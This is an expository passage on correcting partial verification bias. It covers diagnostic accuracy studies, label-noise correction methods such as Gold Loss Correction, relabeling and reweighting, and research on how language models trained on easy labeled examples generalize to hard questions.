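Good tests miss few cases, which makes their sensitivity hard to estimate from partly verified data. Suppose biopsies in the worked example had found disease in two of the 80 negative patients instead of eight. Those two would count as 20, so the corrected sensitivity would be 100/120 = 83%. With one diseased patient it would be 100/110 = 91%, and with none, 100%.

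Cronin and Vickers (2008) measured this instability in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* by simulating studies of 5,000 patients, 10% of them diseased. They summarized accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true AUC was 0.750. In the main simulation, doctors verified 10% of the patients, and the chance of verification rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test scores to 34% in the highest. Verification depended only on the score, so the correction's main assumption held.

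| Share verified | How doctors chose patients | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | 95% intervals containing the true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly high scores | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 60% | Mostly high scores | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | More evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost no low scores | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

The corrected AUC was close to the true value on average in most of these simulations, but a single study could be far off. When only 10% of patients were verified, mostly those with high scores, a study of 5,000 patients was about as precise as one that verified all of its 100 patients. The last two rows show that verifying more patients does not help if the extra patients all have high scores. Verifying six times as many patients gave a worse result because the verified group included fewer of the diseased patients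 whom the test had missed.

Published studies have the same weakness. One study of a test for human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, verified 122 of 435 participants, found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. A PSA study reported an AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. Judging by its figures, it found no cancer among those with PSA below 0.9. One cancer in that group would have reduced the AUC to about 0.78. Using a trial that biopsied men whatever their PSA, Cronin and Vickers estimate that this group of about 2,300 men contained well over 100 cancers. By contrast, a heart-scan study that found 32 missed cases had a fairly stable estimate. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

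Confidence intervals do not always reveal the problem. A common way to compute them is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and records how much the estimate varies. If the data contain no missed cases, none of the new samples will either, so every one gives a sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers suggest planning to give the reference standard to a random sample of test-negative patients that is large enough to find an adequate number of missed cases. Some healthy people would then undergo unnecessary procedures, so whether this is appropriate depends on the disease and the procedure.

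### Resampling the verified patients

The bootstrap can also correct the bias. In Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, the method has four steps:

1. Estimate each patient's chance of verification from the test result.
2. Give each verified patient a weight of one divided by that chance.
3. Draw many samples of the verified patients, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.
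4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity in each sample, and average the results.

In the worked example, each draw is nine times as likely to pick a given biopsied patient who tested negative as one who tested positive. The samples therefore have about the same mix of test results as the full group of patients, and analysts can apply methods designed for complete data to them.

Resampling removed the bias in simulations but was less precise than the Begg-Greenes formula. In one set of simulated studies, with 200 patients and a true sensitivity of 60%, estimates from the verified patients alone averaged 75%, and both corrections averaged about 61%. The standard error was 10.5 percentage points for resampling and 7.2 for Begg-Greenes. The 2025 version draws samples as large as the full group of patients rather than the verified part, which lowered the standard error to 9.0 points. A variant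 that also draws equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients lowered it to 8.4.

Neither version was more precise than the simple formula, and neither adds information about the unverified patients. In the diaphanography data, where only 88 patients had a biopsy, the 2025 method estimated a sensitivity of 29%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 55%.

### When doctors use more than the test result

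All of these corrections fail if the labels are missing not at random. Alonzo describes an extension of Begg-Greenes by Zhou (1993) that allows for this. Let λ be the chance that doctors verify a diseased patient divided by the chance that they verify a healthy patient with the same test result. In the worked example, 72 of the biopsied negative patients are healthy and 8 are diseased, a ratio of 9 to 1, so the estimated number of diseased patients among all 800 negative patients is 800/(1 + 9λ). The table assumes that λ is 1 for positive patients and varies it for negative ones.

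| λ for negative patients | Diseased among the 800 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 145 | 41% | 87% |
| 1 (Begg-Greenes) | 80 | 56% | 88% |
| 2 | 42 | 70% | 88% |
| 5 | 17 | 85% | 89% |

Specificity barely changes, because the large majority of patients who test negative are healthy whatever λ is. Sensitivity more than doubles over the same range. λ is rarely known in practice, but the breast study allows a rough estimate. If the follow-up results are right, doctors took tissue samples from 24 of the 25 cancers with negative cytology and from 115 of the 586 benign tumors, so λ was about 5.

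In *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test*, Kosinski and Barnhart (2003) consider every possible number of diseased patients among the unverified, from none to all, rather than choosing a value for λ. They plot the resulting pairs of sensitivity and specificity and call the plotted area the test ignorance region. In their worked example, 20 patients who tested positive and 720 who tested negative had no biopsy, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 11% (90/818) to 93% (110/118), and the specificity anywhere from 40% to 90%.

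A region this wide seldom shows whether a test is good enough, but it can rule out some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. The uncorrected sensitivity of 92% is possible only if almost none of the patients who tested negative and had no biopsy have the disease. The uncorrected specificity of 44% is possible only if almost all of them do, so the two figures cannot both be right. In the echocardiogram study, Alonzo likewise found that the uncorrected pair fell outside the region and the Begg-Greenes pair fell inside it.

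### From patients to AI outputs

The medical case carries over most directly to a weak grader that flags outputs for human review. A flag corresponds to a positive test, a mistake in the output to disease, and an expert's check to a biopsy. Suppose the worked example describes 1,000 model outputs, of which the grader flags 200. Reviewers who check most of the flagged outputs and few of the others would conclude that the grader catches 92% of mistakes, when the corrected figure is 56%. If the reviewers choose which unflagged outputs to check at random, the labels are missing at random by design. Random checks are easier to justify than random biopsies, because checking a sound output takes only the reviewer's time.

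The analogy is weaker when people choose which outputs to check by how easy they are. Doctors often choose which patients to check largely by a test result that is recorded for every patient. The difficulty of an output may not be recorded, and then the trusted set has a form of spectrum bias that correcting for the grader's flags would not remove.

The remaining error in grading is also likely to go in the opposite direction from the error in medicine. Doctors look for disease, so among patients with negative tests they tend to verify those who seem most likely to have it. That puts λ above 1 and makes Begg-Greenes understate the test's sensitivity. Reviewers who skip tangled outputs are likely to skip the ones with subtle mistakes, which puts λ below 1, so the correction overstates how many mistakes the grader catches.

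Follow-up gives medicine a second source of evidence, because a cancer that a test misses will often grow until it causes symptoms or appears on a later scan. Some mistakes by AI systems also show up later, such as when a program crashes, but an error in a long argument may have no visible effect.

The most serious difference is that a biopsy would work on almost any patient, while some AI outputs, like the tangled answers in the running example, may go unchecked because nobody can check them. Patients usually went without a biopsy because of the cost, the risk or their own refusal, and a study with enough money and volunteers could include them. Suppose reviewers cannot judge 400 of the 800 unflagged outputs, and that 30% of those 400 contain mistakes, compared with 10% of the other 400. The unflagged outputs then contain 120 + 40 = 160 mistakes, and the grader catches 100 of the 260 mistakes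 overall, or 38%. Begg-Greenes would still give 56%, however many of the 400 judgeable outputs reviewers checked.

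## Noise rates, relabeling models and example weights learned from easy cases

The medical corrections estimate how accurate a test is. Developers of machine-learning systems often use a trusted set to repair the pool as well, so that they can train a better model on it. Researchers published several influential methods for this between 2017 and 2020. Some estimate the weak source's noise rates and allow for them in training. Others train a model to correct the labels, or give more weight to pool examples that help a model do well on the trusted set. All of these methods assume that the trusted set is representative, but they fail in different ways when it is not.

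### Estimating noise rates with Gold Loss Correction

Gold Loss Correction, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, estimates the same matrix C of error rates as the label-shift correction, with one column for each true class. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the pool to predict the weak label from the input. For each input x, its output f(x) lists the probability of every possible weak label.
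2. Apply this network to the trusted cases, and average f(x) over the trusted cases of each true class. The average for a class fills that class's column of C.
3. Train a new network g to predict the true label. For a pool case, multiply g(x) by C, which turns the predicted chances of each true class into predicted chances of each weak label, and compare the result with the weak label. For a trusted case, compare g(x) with the trusted label directly.

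Suppose the grader in the running example errs at the same rate e on right and wrong answers. If g gives an answer a chance s of being right, step 3 predicts that the grader will pass it with probability e + (1 − 2e)s. The network can then treat some of the marks as noise instead of learning them all as true.

Step 2 doesn't strictly need the trusted cases to come from the true data distribution. As in the label-shift correction, class proportions can differ between the two sets as long as the cases within each class are distributed the same way in both, but a trusted set of easy answers doesn't meet this condition.

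The method also assumes that the weak label depends on the true label only through the input (step 2) and that noise rates are the same for every input in a class (step 3). These assumptions fit together most naturally when the input determines the true label, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider approximately true in many of their experiments.

The experiments used random trusted sets, so they did not test a mismatch. In one, Hendrycks and colleagues kept 5% of the CIFAR-10 labels as trusted and flipped the others to a different class at 11 rates from 0% to 100%. They reported the area under the resulting error curve, which is roughly the average test error in percent. It was 6.6 for Gold Loss Correction, 39.6 for a network trained only on the trusted pictures and 53.3 for one trained on all the labels without correction. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, replacing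 the estimated noise rates with the true ones reduced the area by only 0.96, so a random trusted set was nearly as good as knowing the noise rates.

The gains were smaller when the wrong labels came from a weak classifier, whose mistakes depend on the image. On CIFAR-10, where that classifier's labels were right 40% of the time, the correction with 5% trusted labels lowered the test error from 27.1% to 21.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that these labels had little systematic bias, since a network trained on them without correction was already far more accurate than the labels.

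### Noise rates from easy answers, applied to hard ones

Suppose half the answers at each difficulty level are right, and the grader mismarks 5% of easy answers and 30% of hard ones, whether they are right or wrong. If the teachers verified only easy answers, the matrix would have a 5% error rate in both columns. By Bayes' rule, an analyst using it would be 95% confident in any mark on a hard answer, but only 70% of those marks are right. The analyst would expect 200 wrong marks among the 4,000 hard answers, but there are 1,200.

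The same mistake affects training. Suppose a group of hard answers are all correct and look alike to the network, and the grader passes 70% of them. The network fits this pass rate when s satisfies e + (1 − 2e)s = 0.70. The table shows s for four trusted sets.

| Trusted set | Error rate in the matrix | Confidence in one mark on a hard answer (truth 70%) | Estimated chance that the group's answers are right (truth 100%) |
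|---|---|---|---|
| Easy answers only | 5% | 95% | 72% |
| 90% easy, as in the running example | 7.5% | 92.5% | 74% |
| Random sample of the pool | 15% | 85% | 79% |
| Hard answers only | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Even a random sample gives the wrong noise rate for hard answers, because a single matrix averages over easy and hard answers. As with the label-shift correction, estimating separate rates for each recorded difficulty level would fix this, given enough verified hard answers.

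Symmetric errors do limited harm. The network underestimates the chance that the answers in the group are right, but 72% is still above one half, so it classifies them correctly. Asymmetric errors can reverse the decision. Suppose the grader passes 95% of right answers at both levels, but also passes 5% of wrong easy answers and 55% of wrong hard ones. Its error rate on hard answers is still 30%. For a group of hard answers that are all wrong, a matrix from easy answers gives s = (0.55 − 0.05)/0.90 = 56%, so the network learns to call them right. A matrix from a random sample would give 43%, which is below one half, so the network would call them wrong. A language-model grader could plausibly make this kind of error if it accepts any confident argument it cannot follow.

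Even with accurate noise rates, the correction needs many similar cases. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) compares the correction with memorizing the noisy labels, where the network's predictions reproduce the mix of labels it saw for each kind of input. The correction very probably helps on inputs that appear often in the training data, but on rare inputs it has a substantial chance of doing worse than memorization.

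For example, suppose the pool contains three nearly identical hard answers, all right, and the analyst knows that the grader's error rate is 30%. The grader has a 19% chance of rejecting exactly two of them. A network that memorizes the marks would then give such answers a 33% chance of being right. The correction solves 0.3 + 0.4s = 0.33 for s, the corrected chance, and gives 8%. It pushes the estimate further toward the majority of the marks, which helps if the majority is right. Most of the marks are wrong 22% of the time with three copies and less than 2% of the time with 25.

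Liu adds that rare cases may also have higher noise rates, because people find them harder to recognize and label. A trusted set drawn from common, easy cases would then be least informative about the labels that are hardest to correct.

### Models that correct the labels

A single matrix cannot express that a grader is reliable on short proofs but not on long ones. A relabeling model can, because it sees the input as well as the weak label. The cleaning network of Veit and colleagues takes the labels that an automatic classifier gave a picture, together with visual features of the picture, and predicts what should be added to or subtracted from each label:

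corrected label = weak label + predicted change, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Veit and colleagues train the cleaning network to match human-verified labels. At the same time, they train an image classifier on the corrected labels for the pool and the verified labels for the trusted set. The two models share visual features. Each training batch contains nine images from the pool for every one from the trusted set, so that the small trusted set still has enough influence on training.

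They compared this with the more common approach of training on the pool and then fine-tuning on the trusted labels. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Over all labels, it was 83.8% for a classifier trained on the weak labels, 85.9% after fine-tuning and 87.7% with the cleaning network. When each of the roughly 6,000 classes counted equally, fine-tuning lowered average precision from 61.8% to 61.5%, probably because many classes had too few trusted labels. With the cleaning network, it was 62.4%.

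These results do not show how the network performs on labels unlike the verified ones. Veit and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the verified pictures and tested it on the rest, and in both sets people had checked only labels that the automatic classifier proposed. The network could learn to remove the classifier's false labels, but the test could not measure how well it added labels the classifier had missed.

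The trusted set must also contain enough examples of both correct and incorrect weak labels. The cleaning network helped most on classes where 20% to 80% of the automatic labels were wrong. On classes where nearly all were wrong, it had almost no examples of correct labels. A trusted set of easy cases instead contains too few incorrect labels. If all 500 verified answers in the running example were easy, only about 25 would have wrong marks, and those would be the mistakes a grader makes on easy answers.

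Suppose a relabeling model trained on easy answers fixes 80% of the wrong marks on easy answers and makes 1% of the correct marks wrong. On hard answers, it fixes only 20% of the wrong marks and makes 10% of the correct ones wrong.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks before relabeling | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Wrong marks repaired | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Correct marks spoiled | 57 | 280 | 337 |
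| Wrong marks after relabeling | 117 | 1,240 | 1,357 |

An easy trusted set would show the error rate falling from 5% to about 2%. Across the pool, it falls only from 15% to 13.6%, and on hard answers it rises. In general, relabeling reduces the number of errors in a group if

error rate × share of wrong labels repaired > (1 − error rate) × share of correct labels spoiled.

This condition is easier to meet where the weak labels are worse. On the hard answers, a model that repairs 20% of the wrong marks can spoil up to 8.6% of the correct ones before it does net harm, but on the easy answers the limit is only 1.1%. A mediocre relabeling model may therefore still be worth using on hard cases, although testing it on an easy trusted set cannot show whether it is.

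*CleanNet* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2018) addressed a related problem, in which people have verified labels for only some classes. It represents each class by a summary of pictures that carry its label, and compares a new picture with that summary to estimate whether the label is correct. Because the comparison works the same way for every class, the model can apply it to classes that nobody verified. How well this works depends on labels going wrong in similar ways across classes. If people verified easily recognized classes, such as zebras, what the model learned may not transfer to similar-looking species of warbler.

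### A test that removed whole topics

The most direct test of a mismatched trusted set comes from work on software that tracks what a user has asked for in a conversation, such as a cheap hotel with parking. *ASSIST* (Ye, Feng and Yilmaz, 2022) trained a model on 1,000 dialogues with clean labels, used it to label a much larger noisy set, and trained a second model on a mixture of the new labels and the original ones. It measured how often the second model got every detail of the user's request right. The mixture raised this from 70.4% to 78.1% on one version of the data, and from 45.7% to 73.8% on an older, noisier version.

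For each domain, such as hotels or trains, Ye and colleagues then removed every dialogue involving that domain from the clean set. The results depended on which domain they removed, but every reduced set still gave a large improvement over having no clean data.

This is encouraging, but it tests a difference in topic rather than difficulty. Booking a train and booking a restaurant both involve times, days and numbers of people, so a model can learn much about one from the other. The second model also had the original noisy labels for the missing domain. Overall accuracy could rise even if accuracy in that domain fell, as long as the other domains improved enough.

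Their theoretical argument is less reassuring about mismatches. It gives the new labels a weight α and the old ones 1 − α. If their average squared errors are A and B, then by the proof the best mixture has an error of AB/(A + B), which is lower than either. The proof assumes that the first model's errors average to zero across possible clean sets and are independent of the errors in the original labels. A model that chooses a single label can strictly meet the first condition only if it always chooses the true label, which would leave nothing to correct.

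For yes-or-no labels from two sources that are each wrong 30% of the time, these assumptions lead the formula to give an equal mixture an error of 0.15. The error would be 0.195 if the sources' mistakes were independent, and 0.30 if they made the same mistakes. A model trained on easy answers might well overlook the same subtle flaws as the weak grader, in which case mixing their labels would do little to reduce the error.

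### Weights that make the trusted set the target

The importance weights described earlier apply to trusted cases and make them resemble the pool. Other methods weight the pool's examples instead and choose the weights to lower the loss on the trusted set, so the trusted set becomes the target that the pool must resemble.

An early method of this kind appeared in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018). Each training step moves the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch from the pool. Let ∇ℓ be the gradient of one pool example's loss, and ∇L the gradient of the average loss on a batch of trusted cases. For a small step of size η, giving the pool example slightly more weight changes the trusted loss at a rate of

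−η (∇L · ∇ℓ).

If the product in brackets is positive, training on the example also improves performance on the trusted cases, and the method gives the example a weight proportional to the product. If the product is negative, the weight is zero. Training on a mislabeled example usually moves the network's predictions away from the trusted labels, so the example tends to receive little weight.

Meta-Weight-Net (2019) replaced the separate calculation for each example with a small network that turns an example's current loss into a weight. The trusted set determines how the network maps losses to weights, including whether a high loss gives a high weight or a low one.

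Dynamic importance weighting, by Fang and colleagues, assumes that the trusted cases, which serve as validation data, come from the target distribution, on which the model will be tested. For each batch, one version computes the current network's losses on pool examples and on trusted ones, then chooses weights that make the two sets of losses match. The weights have an upper limit and must average about 1. The method also needs every kind of case in the target distribution to occur in the pool, a condition that generalized importance weighting later relaxed. A trusted set of easy answers drawn from the pool meets that condition, so checking it would not reveal that the set is unrepresentative of the pool.

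In the ideal case, a pool example with input x and weak label ỹ receives the weight

(frequency of x with label ỹ in the trusted set) / (frequency of x with label ỹ in the pool).

If the input determines the true label, a wrong mark never occurs in the trusted set, so the method gives it a weight of zero, as intended. The weights of the correct marks depend on which answers the teachers verified.

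| Pool answers | Number | Weight if the trusted set is a random sample | Weight if it is 90% easy | Weight if it is all easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, marked correctly | 5,700 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Hard, marked correctly | 2,800 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Marked wrongly | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a random trusted set, the method raises the weight of correctly marked hard answers to make up for the many hard answers with wrong marks. With the running example's trusted set, each correctly marked hard answer counts less than a quarter as much as an easy one. If the trusted set is all easy, the method discards 2,800 good labels on hard answers along with the bad ones, and the loss on the trusted set would still look excellent.

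Methods that use only the loss may also fail to separate correctly marked hard answers from wrongly marked easy ones, because both can have a high loss. In the extreme case, where all correctly marked hard answers have the same loss as the wrongly marked ones, the method cannot separate them at all and would give both a weight of 0.23 to match a trusted set that is 90% easy. Even a random trusted set would barely help, because both would get a weight of 0.93.

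Actual methods may reduce the weight of hard examples less than the ideal weights would. In the method of Ren and colleagues, a hard example keeps its weight if learning from it also improves performance on easy cases, as it might when the same proof technique is useful in both. If the trusted set contains some hard answers and their difficulty is recorded, the analyst can first weight the trusted cases to match the pool. Weights of 2/3 for easy answers and 4 for hard ones restore the pool's proportions, and the pool examples then receive the weights in the random-sample column. But the target for all the hard answers would depend on only 50 verified ones.

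Weights chosen this way do not always help, even when the trusted set is a random sample. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their own method with that of Ren and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels and 5% of the data trusted, the Ren method had an error area of 21.9, much better than the 53.3 without correction but well behind the 6.6 of the Hendrycks method. On CIFAR-100, the Ren method averaged 70.0, worse than the 54.4 without correction.

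The more recent *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) directly tests a mild mismatch between validation and training data. Its method computes each example's weight from the probability the network gives to the example's label and the highest probability it gives to any label. Three adjustable parameters control how much weight goes to easy, moderate and hard examples, and the method updates them on a batch of validation data after each training step. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, the method raised accuracy by 1.35 percentage points when the validation and training pictures came from the same distribution, and by 1.01 points when the validation pictures were flipped, rotated and recolored.

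A rotated picture of a tractor is not much like a harder problem. LiLAW's robustness also probably owes something to how little it takes from the validation set. With 20% of the training labels wrong, it gained 0.67 points using a clean validation set and 0.59 points using one with 90% noise. That difference may be due to chance, since accuracy with LiLAW had a standard deviation of 0.28 points across repeated runs. A method that barely depends on whether the validation labels are correct should also tolerate modest changes in the pictures. A method that takes more information from the trusted set could gain more from a good set and lose more from a biased one.

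### Filtering for reliable labels leaves easier questions

Filtering is weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. Even without a trusted set, it can favor easy cases if developers keep the labels the weak source seems most certain about. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, where a weak language model supplies the training answers for a stronger one.

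The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered each question from the MATH competition set ten times. If the most common answer appeared often enough, the question and that answer became training data for the 70-billion-parameter version. Raising the threshold made the kept answers more accurate, but it also changed which questions remained. Their average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's scale from 1 to 5, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%.

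| Answers kept for training | Strong model's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| All | 27.2% |
| Same answer in at least 5 of 10 attempts | 30.0% |
| At least 7 of 10 | 34.4% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 32.6% |
| All 10 | 22.6% |

With the strictest filter, the strong model did worse than with no filter and slightly worse than its weak teacher, which scored 23.8%. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard and varied questions. Stricter filters also leave fewer questions, so the smaller training set may explain part of it. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the difference between the 70% and 90% thresholds could be due to chance, but the drop at 100% is far too large for that.

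The best threshold varied a good deal. With DeepSeek models on the same questions, a 30% threshold was best, giving an accuracy of 21.2%, compared with 16.8% with no filter and 12.0% at a 90% threshold. A developer therefore needs labeled test questions to choose a threshold. If those questions were mostly easy, the developer would probably choose too strict a filter, because the test would measure the benefit of cleaner labels but not the harm from losing hard questions.

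Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded questions by having the newly trained strong model answer them. They again kept only the answers on which it was consistent, added them to the first set and retrained the original strong model on the combined set. The combined set was closer to the full set in difficulty and mix of topics. The best result on MATH rose from 34.4% to 35.2%, which is well within sampling error. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it rose from 80.3% to 81.5%. Adding the new answers without filtering them did not improve accuracy on GSM8K and usually lowered it. The second round still assumes that the strong model is right when it is consistent, and an easy trusted set cannot test that assumption on the hardest questions.

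## Language models trained on easy gold labels and tested on hard questions

A developer can set the weak labels aside instead of repairing them, and train only on the trusted ones. If people verified only easy cases, the result depends on easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model trained only on easy labeled cases does on hard ones. Researchers have measured this many times in language models, with conflicting results.

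### The supervision gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave the same hard test questions to a model trained on easy questions, to one trained on hard questions and to one with no training on the task. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, is

(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If the untrained model gets 50% right, easy training raises this to 58% and hard training to 60%, easy training has recovered 8/10 = 80% of the gap. The ratio is unstable when the gap is small. With accuracies of 50%, 51% and 52% it is 50%, and an error of one point in the middle figure would change it to 0% or 100%.

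The formula resembles the "performance gap recovered" metric from Burns and colleagues, who use the weak teacher as the baseline. Hase and colleagues use the untrained strong model instead because it can already be much better than a trained weak model.

They measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how poorly a group of smaller models predicted the answer. In the main tests, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2 70B. The table gives the results on hard questions from four datasets.

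| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% (± 10) |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% (± 59) |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% (± 93) |
| GSM8K, word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% (± 60) |

On ARC, easy data recovered 98% of the gap when questions were sorted into easy and hard by expert ratings, and 100% when they were sorted by the kind of thinking required. The usual summary, that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap, matches the estimates, but only the ARC figures are precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero. High recovery also does not mean high accuracy. On the hard GSM8K problems, the model got fewer than 30% right whether its examples were easy, medium or hard.

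Easy labels can also be cheaper to collect and less often wrong. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. They also tested hard labels that were wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy data was better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since experts correctly answer at most about 72% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA, a science benchmark.

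In the running example, the grader mismarks 30% of hard answers, while the teachers' labels on easy ones are correct. The noise result suggests that a few hundred trusted easy labels could be more useful than the same number of weak hard ones. But the pool has 4,000 weakly labeled hard answers, and more labels can make up for a lot of random noise.

Training recovered less of the gap as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. The share recovered did not depend noticeably on model size between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

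### Chess puzzles and other early tests

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues tested the same idea on chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings are based on how people did when they tried to solve them. They trained models from the GPT-4 family to find the first move of puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more.

Training on easy puzzles improved overall test accuracy. The benefit extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the trained models did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. The models without it were hard to beat because their pretraining data included games by strong players.

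For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They used only correct labels and kept the number of training examples fixed, so only difficulty varied. Including harder questions generally raised test accuracy, so training only on easy questions reduced accuracy even without label errors. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well. When GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty instead, generalization from the easiest 30% or 50% looked very good, but Burns and colleagues warn that noisy rankings could have produced this result. If some questions ranked as easy are really hard, the test is less demanding than it appears.

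### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by measuring difficulty more precisely. They used item response theory, which examination boards use to put the difficulty of questions and the ability of students on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability, an 88% chance if its ability is 2 units higher than the difficulty, and a 12% chance if it is 2 units lower. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers.

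The answers came from a public leaderboard, with 4,354 to 5,870 models for each of six datasets. Estimating the questions' difficulty from a random quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same ranking. Kordi and colleagues also tried versions with extra parameters, for example to allow for lucky guesses, but one version placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

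The resulting difficulty scores had little to do with human measures of difficulty. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forward fell in the hardest tenth, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got it wrong. A college-level question about classifying an enzyme fell in the easiest tenth. Longer answers were associated with greater difficulty in MATH (correlation 0.56) but with lower difficulty in MMLU-Pro (−0.28).

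Kordi and colleagues then split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. They measured how much fine-tuning changed each model's accuracy.

The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the difficulty gap grew, sometimes falling below zero. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring groups but quickly got worse on the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also limited. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups lowered accuracy on easy questions. On ARC, training on any group made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but the Llama models showed hardly any.

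### Why the findings differ

The papers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly before training and 61% after training on either easy or hard data. Hase and colleagues would correctly report that easy data recovered 100% of the gap, because it helped as much as hard data did. Kordi and colleagues would also be correct to report a gain of one percentage point, which shows that the easy data barely helped.

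The starting models also differed. Hase and colleagues used a base model not trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K as a whole, it got 4.8% right with no solved examples and 56.2% with eight. This large gap left easy examples much room to raise accuracy, and some of the gain may come from learning what a solution should look like. Hase and colleagues tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivially simple questions in the right format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone did not explain the results there.

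Kordi and colleagues started with models already tuned to follow instructions, so further training could improve them less and harm them more. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model considerably worse, and the researchers had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by models. Some of the losses on distant groups may therefore be side effects of fine-tuning that have little to do with difficulty.

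Solved examples in a prompt do not change the model's parameters, which limits the damage they can do. But Hase and colleagues also fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 160 examples and still recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on three of the four datasets, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the difference. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned more heavily, updating every parameter over five passes through a group of questions. The groups held about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but only about 76 for the smallest dataset.

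Kordi and colleagues put more weight on how difficulty was measured. Many questions that people consider easy are hard for models, so a model trained on a set chosen by human judgments of difficulty also trains on hard questions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery with their model-based measure of difficulty. Human measures are also often the relevant ones for trusted labels, because people decide what to verify based on what is easy for people.

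The two papers' findings about the size of the gap are consistent. Splitting a dataset into easy, medium and hard parts leaves the easy and hard parts fairly close in difficulty, while splitting it into ten groups allows much larger differences. The drop from 74% to 57% with third-grade examples fits the fading that Kordi and colleagues observed. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

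Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. For example, ten grade-school questions can prompt a model that learned college physics in pretraining to answer college physics questions correctly, even though the examples contain no college physics. If so, easy labels should work well only where the model already has the ability. Neither paper could rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, so some of the correct answers may have been memorized.

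### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Reinforcement learning offers a better test of whether training on easy problems can teach something new, because the model practices on its own attempts instead of copying solutions. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them against the trusted answer, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. With a chance p of answering correctly and G answers per group, the chance of a mixed group is

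1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight, this is over 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on either the easiest or the hardest tenth of GSM8K, judging difficulty by how often the model itself succeeded. Training on the easiest tenth raised test accuracy by 3 to 15 percentage points, while training on the hardest tenth raised it by 34 to 39. For a fourth, weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, fewer questions were trivial and the gains were nearly equal, at 36.5 and 40.3 points. Easy labels therefore helped little mainly when the model could already answer most of the questions.

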